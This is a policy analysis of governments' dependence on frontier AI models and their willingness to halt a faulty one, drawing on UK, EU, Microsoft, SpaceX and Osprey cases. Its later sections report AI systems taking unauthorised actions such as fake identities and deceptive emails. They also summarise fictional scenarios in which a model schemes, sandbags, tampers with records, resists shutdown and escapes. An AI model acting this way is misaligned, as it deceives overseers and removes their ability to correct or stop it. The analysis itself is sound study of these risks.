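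In *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), a committee of MPs urged ministers to use a 2027 break clause in Palantir's contract for the health service's data platform. Ministers could then build a replacement or find a British supplier. The platform is not a frontier model, but the decision will test whether a dependent government will pay to switch before a crisis forces it to.

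### What the June directive did to allies

The committee published *Rewiring the state* on 3 June 2026, nine days before the US directive that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Foreign governments lost access at the same time as American agencies, but they waited at least four days longer to get Mythos 5 back because it returned first to approved American organisations. A few days made little difference, but the same priority would matter much more in a cutoff lasting months.

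The immediate harm to foreign public services was probably small, for the same reasons as in Washington. But the New Statesman (2026) warned that if such blocks became frequent, they would pose risks to security and to public services that had integrated the technology, since even a close ally could lose access without notice.

Suppose the hypothetical flood relief office were British, and an American order cut off every model it could use for 19 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. Its 20 remaining caseworkers would fall behind by 200 claims a week, leaving a backlog of about 540. British ministers could not lift the order, but they could pay for overtime or ask Washington for an exemption.

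Buying from two American companies would not remove this risk. Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* reports that OpenAI's latest models were later limited to a small group of American companies and organisations that the Trump administration had approved. The Defense Department could turn to ChatGPT and Grok when it gave up Claude, but if a British ministry made the same switch, the US government could still cut it off.

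### Sovereignty as leverage

British ministers had treated technological sovereignty largely as leverage. On this view, Britain doesn't need to own every part of a technology if it leads in something that other countries want. In a March debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), one MP suggested that if Britain led in protein folding, Google might be less inclined to "switch off ChatGPT" when Britain sided with Denmark over Greenland. But ChatGPT belongs to OpenAI, and leverage over one provider may be useless against another.

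In July the same committee's *Science diplomacy* (2026) cited the June directive as evidence of this policy's shortcomings. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, told Computer Weekly that without a realistic plan Britain risked "having its access cut off at the whim of its partners". University of Oxford researchers gave MPs a similar warning that week, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

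The committee wanted ministers to explain how they would balance domestic capability, dependence on trusted partners and wider alliances. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government has resisted listing the capabilities it wants to keep under British control, citing national security. In October the government's science advisers also called for a sovereignty plan. They warned that without one, Britain could become merely a valuable customer for other countries' AI (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*).

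The providers do value Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Anthropic told customers in June that the institute had tested Fable 5 before its release, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. In July the institute was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. Nolan (2026) explains in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards.

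The institute has no legal right to test a model. Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before the model's release on 1 September, although similar American organisations received it, according to a Financial Times report relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some observers saw the decision as a sign of growing protectionism among American developers. The July incident might also have made Anthropic more cautious. Either way, a government that can't test a model early has less evidence of its own when deciding whether its offices should use it.

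### The EU's power to withdraw a model

If the European Commission finds a serious risk from a general-purpose model, the 2024 EU AI Act lets it ask the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. British ministers lack this power. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start of these enforcement powers, seven weeks after the June directive.

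The power to withdraw a model applies only to the European market. An American provider could comply and still run the model for customers elsewhere, so a withdrawal would protect Europeans from the risks of using the model but not from an accident at a laboratory in California.

The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered. For example, a hospital and an army headquarters in the same country might use one American model, which the provider withdraws after the Commission finds that the model hides its actions from its operators. The hospital would lose access, and the army probably would too if it used the same commercial service. If the army had a separate version that it used only for military work, it could argue that the Act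 doesn't apply and keep that version running. Lawyers could dispute this argument, because the exclusion refers to AI systems, while the Commission's withdrawal power applies to the models inside them.

Member states have a reason for the exclusion, since they are responsible for their own national security and can order their own forces to stop using a model. But this leaves the decision to the defence ministry that would lose the tool, or to a government that needs that ministry's support. For civilian uses, the Act better separates those who decide on a withdrawal from those it disrupts. The Commission orders the withdrawal, while the hospitals, town halls and national ministries that bear most of the disruption can lobby the Commission.

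### Domestic suppliers and open-weight models

European governments can make themselves less vulnerable to US government decisions by buying from a European company or by running a model themselves. France has done the most to combine the two. In December 2025 its armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris company, to use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. A US export order to an American provider would not interrupt that service. France also has legal authority over Mistral and could order it to withdraw a model, which it cannot do with Claude or ChatGPT.

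Britain has tried self-hosting on a smaller scale. In *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government*, Lambert (2025), a data scientist at the Department for Business and Trade, writes about running language models on the government's own systems. This usually requires an open-weight model, which the developer can't take away later because the weights have been published.

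To avoid depending on American companies, a government office must also control the computers that run its model. A ministry that runs a French model on Amazon's servers still depends on an American company. About 95% of British central and local public bodies spent money on the largest cloud companies in 2023/24, according to The Next Web (2026), and those companies or their resellers received £9.9 billion of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers.

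Domestic suppliers also need customers. The Bennett School's *Navigating AI sovereignty* (2025) argues that the British government's £2 billion of investment in AI may produce only "managed dependence", because public services buy from established companies by default and British firms lack large early customers. A department with deadlines to meet this year has little reason to choose a weaker British product to help the industry improve over the next five years.

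Open weights protect a government from another government's withdrawal order, but they also make its own shutdown orders harder to carry out. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control after release. A government can delete its own copies of a dangerous model, but neither it nor the developer can recall everyone else's. If many offices have installed the model separately, even an order to stop using it requires finding every copy.

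### Whether a foreign customer would act sooner

A government should arguably find it easier to act against a foreign provider than against a domestic one, because the company's jobs and taxes are mostly elsewhere and its failure would damage another country's industry. Every dispute over access also gives the government another reason to look for alternatives. Britain's parliamentary committees became more insistent on this after June.

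The British government does have ties to the providers, though. It wants them to build data centres and share research, and the institute needs their cooperation to test models. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while continuing to chair ARIA, a public body that funds research. Onwurah's September letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called holding both roles a clear conflict of interest. It also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

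A foreign customer also gets less safety from acting alone. If the danger is in how a model handles files in a British office, an order to stop using it removes that danger, just as it would in Washington. But if the danger is that the model might escape its developer's control, Britain would pay the full cost of switching and be no safer from an escape, because the model would still be running in America. Ministers could then reasonably argue for waiting until the United States acted.

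Dependence on American models probably makes a foreign government more willing to diversify its suppliers in advance, but less willing to drop an American model on its own in an emergency. Diversifying takes money and patience, but dropping a model requires a substitute, which most foreign governments don't yet have. France's agreement with Mistral should make it easier for France to drop an American model. It could also make France slower to act against Mistral, because France would lose its own alternative to American providers.

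Britain's behaviour so far doesn't show whether dependence has held ministers back. In 2026 they had no dedicated power to withdraw a model from the market, so the absence of a withdrawal order can't be attributed to dependence. They could have ordered departments to stop using a provider's products, but, as in Washington, the summer's incidents arose in testing rather than in government offices. *Guardrails for growth* proposes legislation, and the committee has also called for evidence on Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027. An international agreement could cover what a British law can't, but only if the United States agreed to restrain models that its own agencies use.

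## Cases from outside AI: Microsoft, SpaceX and the grounded Osprey fleet

The US government depended on a few suppliers long before it used frontier models. Federal offices run on Microsoft's software, NASA and the military need SpaceX's rockets, and three military services fly the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like a plane. Officials have had to consider doing without each of them. They grounded the Osprey, but they kept buying from Microsoft after a serious security failure and kept most of SpaceX's contracts after the president threatened to cancel them.

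### Microsoft's free upgrades

In the summer of 2021, after a series of cyberattacks on federal agencies, President Biden asked the heads of the largest technology companies for help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services. ProPublica interviewed eight former employees who worked on the offer. Microsoft gave agencies the security features of its top licence, the G5, free for up to a year, and sent consultants to install them. The G5 cost nearly 60% more than the licence that many federal employees had. Agencies had resisted upgrading for years, partly because they already paid other companies for some of the same protection.

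The consultants mattered as much as the price. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered a free year of a single auditing tool, but fewer agencies took it than the company had hoped, because new software takes work to install and learn. This time consultants worked inside the agencies, set up the products and trained the staff. Former salespeople said this was supposed to make the upgrades "sticky". They also advised agencies to save money by dropping rival security products, which left agencies that did so with no other product in place when the free year ended.

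The former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 in 2022 and 2023. Microsoft replied that its only goal was to answer an urgent request from the administration, that agencies were free to buy elsewhere, and that they kept the upgrades because the products worked well. John Sherman, then the department's chief information officer, said "we knew it worked". A good product can still be hard to leave, and one former sales leader said it was "explicit that this was the end game". A vice president had asked staff to forecast which customers would be paying when the trial ended, though Microsoft called such forecasts routine.

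The nominal prices for AI models in 2025 also came with technical help or training from some providers.

### The 2023 breach and what agencies bought afterwards

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, investigated the intrusion for the Department of Homeland Security. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that the hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open government mailboxes too. The hackers got into the account of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

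The board concluded that the breach should never have happened and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Nine months after discovering the breach, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key. It had also left a mistaken explanation on its website for six months.

The State Department discovered the breach before Microsoft did because the department had bought the G5 licence, which included a log of who had opened each mailbox. Microsoft's failure therefore gave other agencies a reason to buy a more expensive Microsoft product. The board wanted cloud companies to provide such logs at no extra charge, and suggested that Microsoft consider putting security ahead of new features.

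Federal purchases do not appear to have fallen afterwards. In May 2024, a month after the board published its report, Senators Eric Schmitt and Ron Wyden complained that the Pentagon was "doubling down" on a failed strategy by planning to depend more on Microsoft, according to Axios' *Senators express "serious concern" with Pentagon's Microsoft plan* (2024). Garland (2025) estimated that Microsoft received about $5 billion a year in federal awards, out of roughly $20 billion that the government spent on commercial software. That estimate calls for some caution because NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Microsoft's competitors, supported the paper.

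In 2026 the Defense Department signed a five-year agreement for Microsoft products, worth about $9.7 billion, through the reseller Dell (Department of War's *Modernizing the Arsenal of Freedom*). TechRadar notes that the agreement combines existing budgets and adds no new funding. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, expects it to save $422 million a year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Targets ‘License Sprawl’ With $9.69B Microsoft Contract*. The department may pay Microsoft less while using its software just as much. The figures count different things, so we can't use them to calculate how fast spending grew, but none of them is evidence that agencies moved away from Microsoft.

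Agencies had some good reasons to stay with Microsoft. The company fixed the vulnerability within about ten days of learning how the hackers got in, and replacing its software on millions of computers would have taken years and introduced new weaknesses. So continued purchases alone don't prove that dependence overrode safety concerns.

The approval of another Microsoft product, GCC High, provides stronger evidence. GCC High is a set of cloud services for sensitive government data, and FedRAMP began reviewing its security in 2020. According to ProPublica's investigation, Microsoft never supplied the diagrams reviewers wanted showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. FedRAMP gave up in October 2023, after 480 hours of work, and told Microsoft it would have to start again.

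Agencies were allowed to use Microsoft's GCC High (GCC-H) while FedRAMP reviewed it, and the Justice Department had deployed it in 2020. In December 2023, two months after FedRAMP abandoned the review, the department's chief information officer sat on Microsoft's side of the table at a meeting with FedRAMP and criticised the reviewers. A new FedRAMP team restarted the review in 2024 and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved the product, with conditions, on 26 December 2024. It gave a reason in its summary: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H."

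This closely matches the argument for hesitation in the first section. The reviewers thought the risk was unknown and possibly serious, a dependent department lobbied them, and they cited disruption to users as a reason to approve. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. No one has shown that the approval led to a breach.

Officials have been more willing to change how Microsoft runs its services. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China were helping to maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched a review, and Microsoft said it would stop using engineers in China for the department's work. The department gave up little through that change, because it kept the software.

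### The threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts

On 5 June 2025, during a quarrel with Elon Musk over a budget bill, President Trump posted that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts". Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the spacecraft that carries astronauts and supplies to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat a few hours later.

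Carrying out either threat would have been damaging. SpaceX had roughly $22 billion in federal contracts, according to Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam*. Dragon was the only working American spacecraft that could carry crews to the station, so without it NASA would have depended on Russia. SpaceX had also made 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program* (2025). Its main rival for military launches, United Launch Alliance (ULA), had a new rocket called Vulcan, but the Space Force had certified it only that March, after years of delays, and it had not yet flown a military mission.

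The administration then checked how much it needed SpaceX. On 9 June a GSA official asked the Defense Department, NASA and other agencies to fill in "scorecards" listing the value of each contract and whether any competitor could do the work, according to *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025). Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials found most of the contracts essential to the Defense Department and NASA. The Journal described the review as a search for waste, while Reuters' sources said the White House was preparing for possible retaliation against Musk.

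The SpaceX case is the best-documented example of the US government considering action against a supplier and holding back because it needed the supplier. The evidence is still second-hand, from people familiar with the review who talked to reporters. The quarrel was also already cooling, so Trump might have dropped the idea anyway. Nobody involved had claimed that SpaceX's rockets were dangerous, and a president who would give up a grudge to avoid losing a supplier might still act against that supplier to prevent a disaster.

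Within days of the quarrel, NASA and the Pentagon pressed SpaceX's competitors to develop replacements, and in July 2026 the Space Force added two start-ups, Impulse Space and Relativity Federal, to the companies that may compete for military launches (Novelly (2026), in *Space Force adds two startups to military’s growing list*).

By October 2026 the government had few working alternatives to SpaceX. Booster problems had grounded Vulcan, and Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket had exploded in May on the company's only Florida launchpad. The Space Force moved six military launches to SpaceX (SatNews (2026), *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding*). SpaceX was meanwhile planning to replace its Falcon 9 rocket with Starship, which many military satellites are not designed to fit. SpaceX declined to carry three future military satellite missions, and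 no other company offered to take them (Boggioni (2026), *Pentagon blindsided as Musk's SpaceX disrupts military satellite program*). A senior Space Force official played down the problem.

SpaceX's share of American launches fell from 95% in 2024 to 85% in 2025, if the two published counts are comparable, but the government remained almost as dependent on the company. It had several approved suppliers, but few were ready, as with the AI agreements for classified networks.

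SpaceX now also provides frontier models, since it has absorbed xAI, which makes Grok. If the government ordered Grok off its systems, it would be acting against the company that launches most of its satellites. Musk's threat over Dragon suggests that officials would at least have to consider how SpaceX might respond.

### The Osprey grounding

On 29 November 2023 an Air Force Osprey crashed off the Japanese island of Yakushima, killing all eight people aboard. Other Ospreys kept flying for a week. On 6 December, after early evidence suggested a mechanical failure, the Naval Air Systems Command grounded every version of the Osprey, about 400 aircraft. The command manages the Osprey for the three services that use it and decides whether it is safe to fly.

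Some users had better substitutes than others. The Navy used the C-2A Greyhound, an older cargo plane it was retiring, to supply its aircraft carriers. The Marine Corps, which flies most of the Ospreys, had already retired the helicopters the Ospreys replaced, so it could cover only part of their work with other aircraft.

The command let the Osprey fly again on 8 March 2024, after 93 days. Engineers knew by then which part had failed, but not why. The services added inspections and required crews to stay within 30 minutes of a suitable airfield. This seriously limited an aircraft valued for its range, especially on flights to ships far out at sea. In August 2024 Air Force investigators blamed a broken gear and the crew's decision to keep flying despite repeated warnings.

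The command recommended another pause that December, after weak metal in a gearbox nearly caused a crash in New Mexico. Flights resumed within weeks under further limits. A year later, the Navy said in a review that it expected to be replacing the gearboxes into the 2030s.

The Osprey grounding is good evidence that dependent users sometimes stop using what they depend on. The Marine Corps went without its main troop transport for three months, though nobody outside the military had forced it to. But the services resumed flights before they had removed the fault, which suggests that their need for the aircraft affected how long they were willing to wait.

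An earlier fault fits the counter-case less well. In August 2022 the Air Force's special operations command grounded its 52 Ospreys for about two weeks because their clutches could slip and suddenly re-engage. The Marine Corps, which had far more Ospreys and would have lost the most by grounding them, kept flying. Five Marines had died in a crash that June, which investigators later traced to the same clutch problem. The Marine Corps had known about the problem for years and thought its pilots could handle it, so dependence isn't the only explanation for its decision.

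### Why the Osprey stopped and the others did not

| | Microsoft | SpaceX | Osprey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raised the question | The theft of officials' email in 2023 | A political quarrel in 2025 | A crash that killed eight people in 2023 |
| Substitutes | Rivals for individual products, but no quick replacement for the whole set | Few for military launches, and no American one for crews | Older aircraft for some missions |
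| Visibility of the harm | Clear once found, but the cause stayed unknown | No harm from the rockets was at issue | Immediate and fatal |
| Who could stop | Each agency for its own systems, or the White House for all | The president and the agencies holding the contracts | The military's own aviation commands |
| What happened | Agencies kept buying | Officials kept most of the contracts | A 93-day grounding, then restricted flights |

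A lack of substitutes can't explain the whole difference, because the Marine Corps also lacked a good replacement for the Osprey. But the harm from the Osprey was much easier to see. Eight people had died, and another crash could have killed more at any time. Stolen email causes damage slowly and mostly out of sight, and agencies could keep using Microsoft's service while the company repaired it.

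It also mattered who had the authority to decide. The Naval Air Systems Command could ground the Ospreys without permission from a supplier or a court. Its job includes judging whether aircraft are safe, so its engineers would have had to answer for another crash. FedRAMP's job was to judge security, but agencies could use GCC High before it finished its review, so by then a refusal would have disrupted their work. In the SpaceX review, the agencies that reported on whether they needed the contracts would themselves have lost the services if the contracts were canceled.

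The military could also ground the Ospreys temporarily, because it owned the aircraft, kept the crews and could resume flying whenever it chose. Agencies that left Microsoft would have had to move their email and files to another company's systems, and few would do that as a three-month precaution.

ULA's Vulcan rocket was also grounded despite poor substitutes. The grounding left the Space Force more dependent on SpaceX, but a rocket failure can destroy a satellite that took years to build. Novelly (2026) points out in *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"* that future military missions need several reliable rockets.

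### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Microsoft is harder to replace than most frontier models today. Its products hold an agency's email and documents and control who can log in, whereas an agency that gives up a chat tool keeps its files and can usually connect another model. Officials would therefore probably be less reluctant to drop one AI provider than the Microsoft case suggests. The case could become a better guide if agencies let AI agents run whole procedures.

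The danger was also different. Outsiders had exploited a fault in Microsoft's systems, and the company could shut them out while its customers kept working. If an AI model pursued goals its developer did not intend, there would be no intruder to shut out, and the main risk might come from using the model while the developer repaired it. Officials who were used to waiting for Microsoft's repairs might be too willing to keep using the model while they waited for a fix.

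The FedRAMP episode applies more directly to AI, because the same programme clears AI services for federal use. It now has about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget. A new model can reach agencies through a service that already has clearance, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did. GSA says FedRAMP's oversight is stronger than when it began reviewing GCC High. GSA also says FedRAMP's job is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk, but many agencies lack the staff to use that information.

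Rockets take much longer to replace than models. The Space Force chose ULA as one of its two main launch companies in 2020 but did not certify ULA's Vulcan rocket until 2025. The military replaced Claude in about seven months. SpaceX's position is therefore more like that of all frontier providers together than that of any single provider.

Even so, the military would feel the loss of launches more slowly than the loss of every model. If launches stopped, satellites already in orbit would mostly keep working, and the effect would grow as they aged. Stopping the training of new models would also have a gradual effect, but stopping existing models from running would disrupt the military right away.

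The Osprey comparison fails mainly on control and evidence. The military owns its aircraft, but a provider or a contractor usually runs the models that agencies use. The copies of Claude on sealed military networks were the closest match to the Osprey, because the department could have ordered its contractors to switch them off without Anthropic's help. However, no federal office has both the job of certifying that a frontier model is fit for military use and the power to shut down every copy if it is not.

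Investigators can also recover a broken gear and inspect the same part in 400 aircraft, whereas a model's fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain situations, and testers may not be able to reproduce it. Osprey crews can die when the aircraft fails, which gives the services that fly it a strong reason to stop. A faulty model in a benefits office or an intelligence system may mostly harm people outside the organization, while its users notice only faster work.

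## Scenarios in which the state relies on a misaligned model

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. There is no public case of a government finding strong evidence of serious misalignment in a model its offices depended on. The July breach of Hugging Face came closest, but it happened during OpenAI's testing.

Two works from 2025 describe what might happen when a state relies on a misaligned model. One is a story about a single decision, and the other is a theory of how a state might slowly lose its reasons to serve its people.

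### The vote in AI 2027

AI 2027, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote it with four co-authors.

By September 2027 OpenBrain has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. About 300,000 copies make a year's worth of progress in training methods every week, and Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. Its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, so Agent-4 now treats the company's rules as obstacles. It secretly plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4's aims rather than the company's.

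In October a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo about Agent-4 to the New York Times. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee, on which several government officials sit beside OpenBrain's leaders. The committee has to decide whether the company should stop using Agent-4. The safety researchers offer it three findings:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, which is work on making models pursue the intended aims. This suggests that the undisturbed model has been holding back.
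- Tools that read the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, even in tasks that give it no reason to. These tools also raise false alarms.
- Experiments suggest that if a model were working against the company, current methods could not reliably detect or fix it. This shows that Agent-4 could be hiding something, but not that it is.

Other researchers and executives reply that none of this is conclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They see only two ways to slow down without losing the lead: sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiating a last-minute treaty. Two months of research at Agent-4's pace equals more than eight years of ordinary progress, so even a short pause looks like a huge concession. The chief executive proposes extra training and monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

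The committee votes 6–4, and the authors wrote an ending for each result.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | 6–4 to slow down and reassess |
| First steps | Quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear | OpenBrain cuts the copies' shared memory and brings in outside researchers |
| Agent-4 | Builds Agent-5 to protect its own interests | Isolated copies contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts the model down |
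| The lead over China | The United States extends it | The United States loses it, then regains it by merging its AI companies' computing power |
| The end | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | A small committee controls a superintelligence and mostly uses it well |

In the slowdown, the committee first restricts Agent-4, then gathers better evidence, and only then ends its use. OpenBrain can continue its research without Agent-4 because it still has Agent-3, an older model. The president also uses the Defense Production Act to transfer five competitors' computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The transfer requires the competitors' leaders to cooperate.

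Operational dependence has little to do with the vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain's research relies on the model, but most government offices have never used it, and the main argument for continuing is the rivalry with China. The government itself becomes dependent later in the race ending. By December 2027 Agent-5 advises most senior officials, for whom losing it would feel "as disabling as having to work without a laptop", as well as like losing a best friend. AI 2027 says that people could probably still switch it off at that point. Officials and the company had agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres, but nobody uses it because nobody with the power to order a shutdown wants one.

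AI 2027 is an argument in the form of a story, so it can't serve as evidence of what officials would do. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. But its authors wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible to them, and then looked for a more hopeful path from the same starting point. The rivalry argument also has a gap, because keeping Agent-4 does not keep the United States ahead if the model is working against its developers.

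*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a follow-up from early 2026, instead assumes that OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind and that Agent-4 resists being shut down. The president orders Agent-4 and a competitor's model, Elara-3, to test each other. The results are ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with its own records. Officials still judge Agent-4 more likely than not to be misaligned, so the president orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy of it, while Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

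Having a substitute presumably makes this order easier to give, but the order comes too late to work fully. Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of the model, and that copy spreads to computers around the world.

### A state that needs its people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that needs no secret plan by any model. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but also because states can't function without them. As AI takes over more of what citizens do, the second reason weakens in several areas at once:

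- **Work.** Human officials run the state and use judgement in applying its rules. If AI systems do this instead, the state needs fewer people's cooperation, and its decisions may become too complex for citizens to challenge.
- **Tax.** A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If most revenue comes from the profits of AI, that reason weakens. The authors compare this to states that live on oil money and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.
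- **Defence and policing.** Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and a government can't do too much harm to the population they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of this restraint and make protest easier to suppress.

Governments would still have strong reasons to adopt AI, because it makes administration cheaper and more predictable and a country that held back might fall behind its rivals. In this account, the state itself is the misaligned system, even if each model does what its agency asked.

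The theory implies two further reasons for a government to hesitate before ordering a halt. If half of its revenue came from taxes on AI companies, stopping their models could sharply reduce its budget just as its offices lost their software. And if the models were mainly harming people whose work and taxes the government no longer needed, officials would have less reason to accept these losses to protect them.

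In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence through gradual disempowerment, but doubts that everyone would. Davidson expects the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies to keep their formal power. Aligned models would warn them of what was coming, and such a small group should be able to coordinate, so the likely result would be extreme concentration of power. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned models is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Davidson also thinks that people can respond to a gradual problem as it appears, with much better information than they have now.

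Part of the reply is that formal power can remain after real power is gone. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king decides very little. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay by one of the original paper's authors, criticises the common habit of answering a worry about one system by assuming that another will solve the problem. For example, people who worry that AI will take away workers' economic power often hear that the state will redistribute the money, but the state would also have less reason to do so.

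Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the theory leaves out organised resistance. In Jedlička's reading, its feedback loops all make matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička expects people to react to what they think is coming, perhaps well before the technology arrives, and so change its course. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect economic pressure to influence politics and culture too, which would make resistance harder to organise.

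Both critics are probably right that a slow decline leaves time to act. But that time helps with a shutdown order only if the state can still manage without the model. Once the hypothetical flood relief office has let half its caseworkers go, it no longer has enough people to do the work by hand, even if it learns more about the danger.

### When a second supplier gives no protection

The Defense Department now buys frontier models from several providers. How much that helps depends on whether their models have the same faults.

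Suppose a government has 400 offices like the flood office, with 100 using each of four providers' models. Each office handles 400 claims a week with a model and 200 without. If the government drops one provider and its 100 offices take two weeks to switch, they fall behind by 40,000 claims in total, and then the backlog stops growing. The other three providers each take on about a third more work.

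If all four models have the fault, or a halt order covers them all, the backlog grows by 80,000 claims a week and reaches 800,000 after ten weeks.

The chance of this depends heavily on how much of the risk the models share. This illustration assumes that each model has a 10% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. In the last column, about half of that risk comes from a single cause that would affect all four models.

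| | One provider | Four providers, unrelated faults | Four providers, half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that every model is faulty | 10% | 0.01% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one is faulty | 10% | 34% | 23% |

Buying from four companies almost eliminates the risk of losing every model at once if the models' faults are unrelated, but only halves it if half the risk is shared. With more suppliers, the government will also have to stop using a model more often, so it needs to be good at switching.

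There are theoretical reasons to expect models from different developers to share some faults. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that the usual explanations for misalignment, such as training that rewards the wrong behaviour, aren't specific to one company's methods. Severe misalignment in one developer's model is therefore evidence that others may have it too, and each of the other developers should explain why it doesn't expect the same fault in its own. After such a fault is discovered, officials might have to wait weeks for convincing explanations, and they might stop using every model in the meantime.

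The evidence on whether different models make the same errors is mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and a common basic design could all explain this. But any forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so part of the correlation may come from the questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement the analyst expected.

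Tests of bad behaviour show larger differences between companies. *AM-Bench* (2026) put ten frontier models through 35 scenarios designed to reveal harmful actions by AI agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved in 62% of cases on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in almost none. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models and found that every model family was vulnerable to inputs written to make it misbehave. An attacker might therefore be able to turn both a government's main model and its backup against it in similar ways.

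Using several suppliers probably protects a government against the kinds of misalignment that researchers can now detect. The tests can't show that it also protects against a fault like Agent-4's, because a model that hides its aims may behave well when it recognises a test. A government may also have fewer independent models than contracts, because suppliers such as Perplexity offer other companies' models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses research suggesting that systems built on the same model or training data tend to fail together.

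### Preparing to work without frontier models

Gruetzemacher (2026) found that researchers have written a great deal about preventing a loss of control over AI and very little about what to do afterwards. His proposed framework covers both containing the system and building institutions that can withstand the incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) also calls for emergency plans. If a government's offices depend on the model, its plan has to include a way to keep those offices working.

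**Human skills** are the only backup that would still be available under a halt order covering every model. If the flood office had kept 30 caseworkers instead of 20, it could decide 300 claims a week by hand, and its backlog would grow half as fast. But it would pay ten more salaries every year for an emergency that might never come, so an office under budget pressure is unlikely to do this unless required to.

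Congress has begun to consider this problem in the military. The U.S. Senate's *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness (WARP) Act* (2026), a bill from June, would require an assessment of which military jobs are most likely to lose skills through reliance on AI, and how much time and money it would take to recover them. The assessment would also cover when troops need deliberate practice to preserve their independent judgement. It would give the Defense Department a much better idea of the consequences of a halt order.

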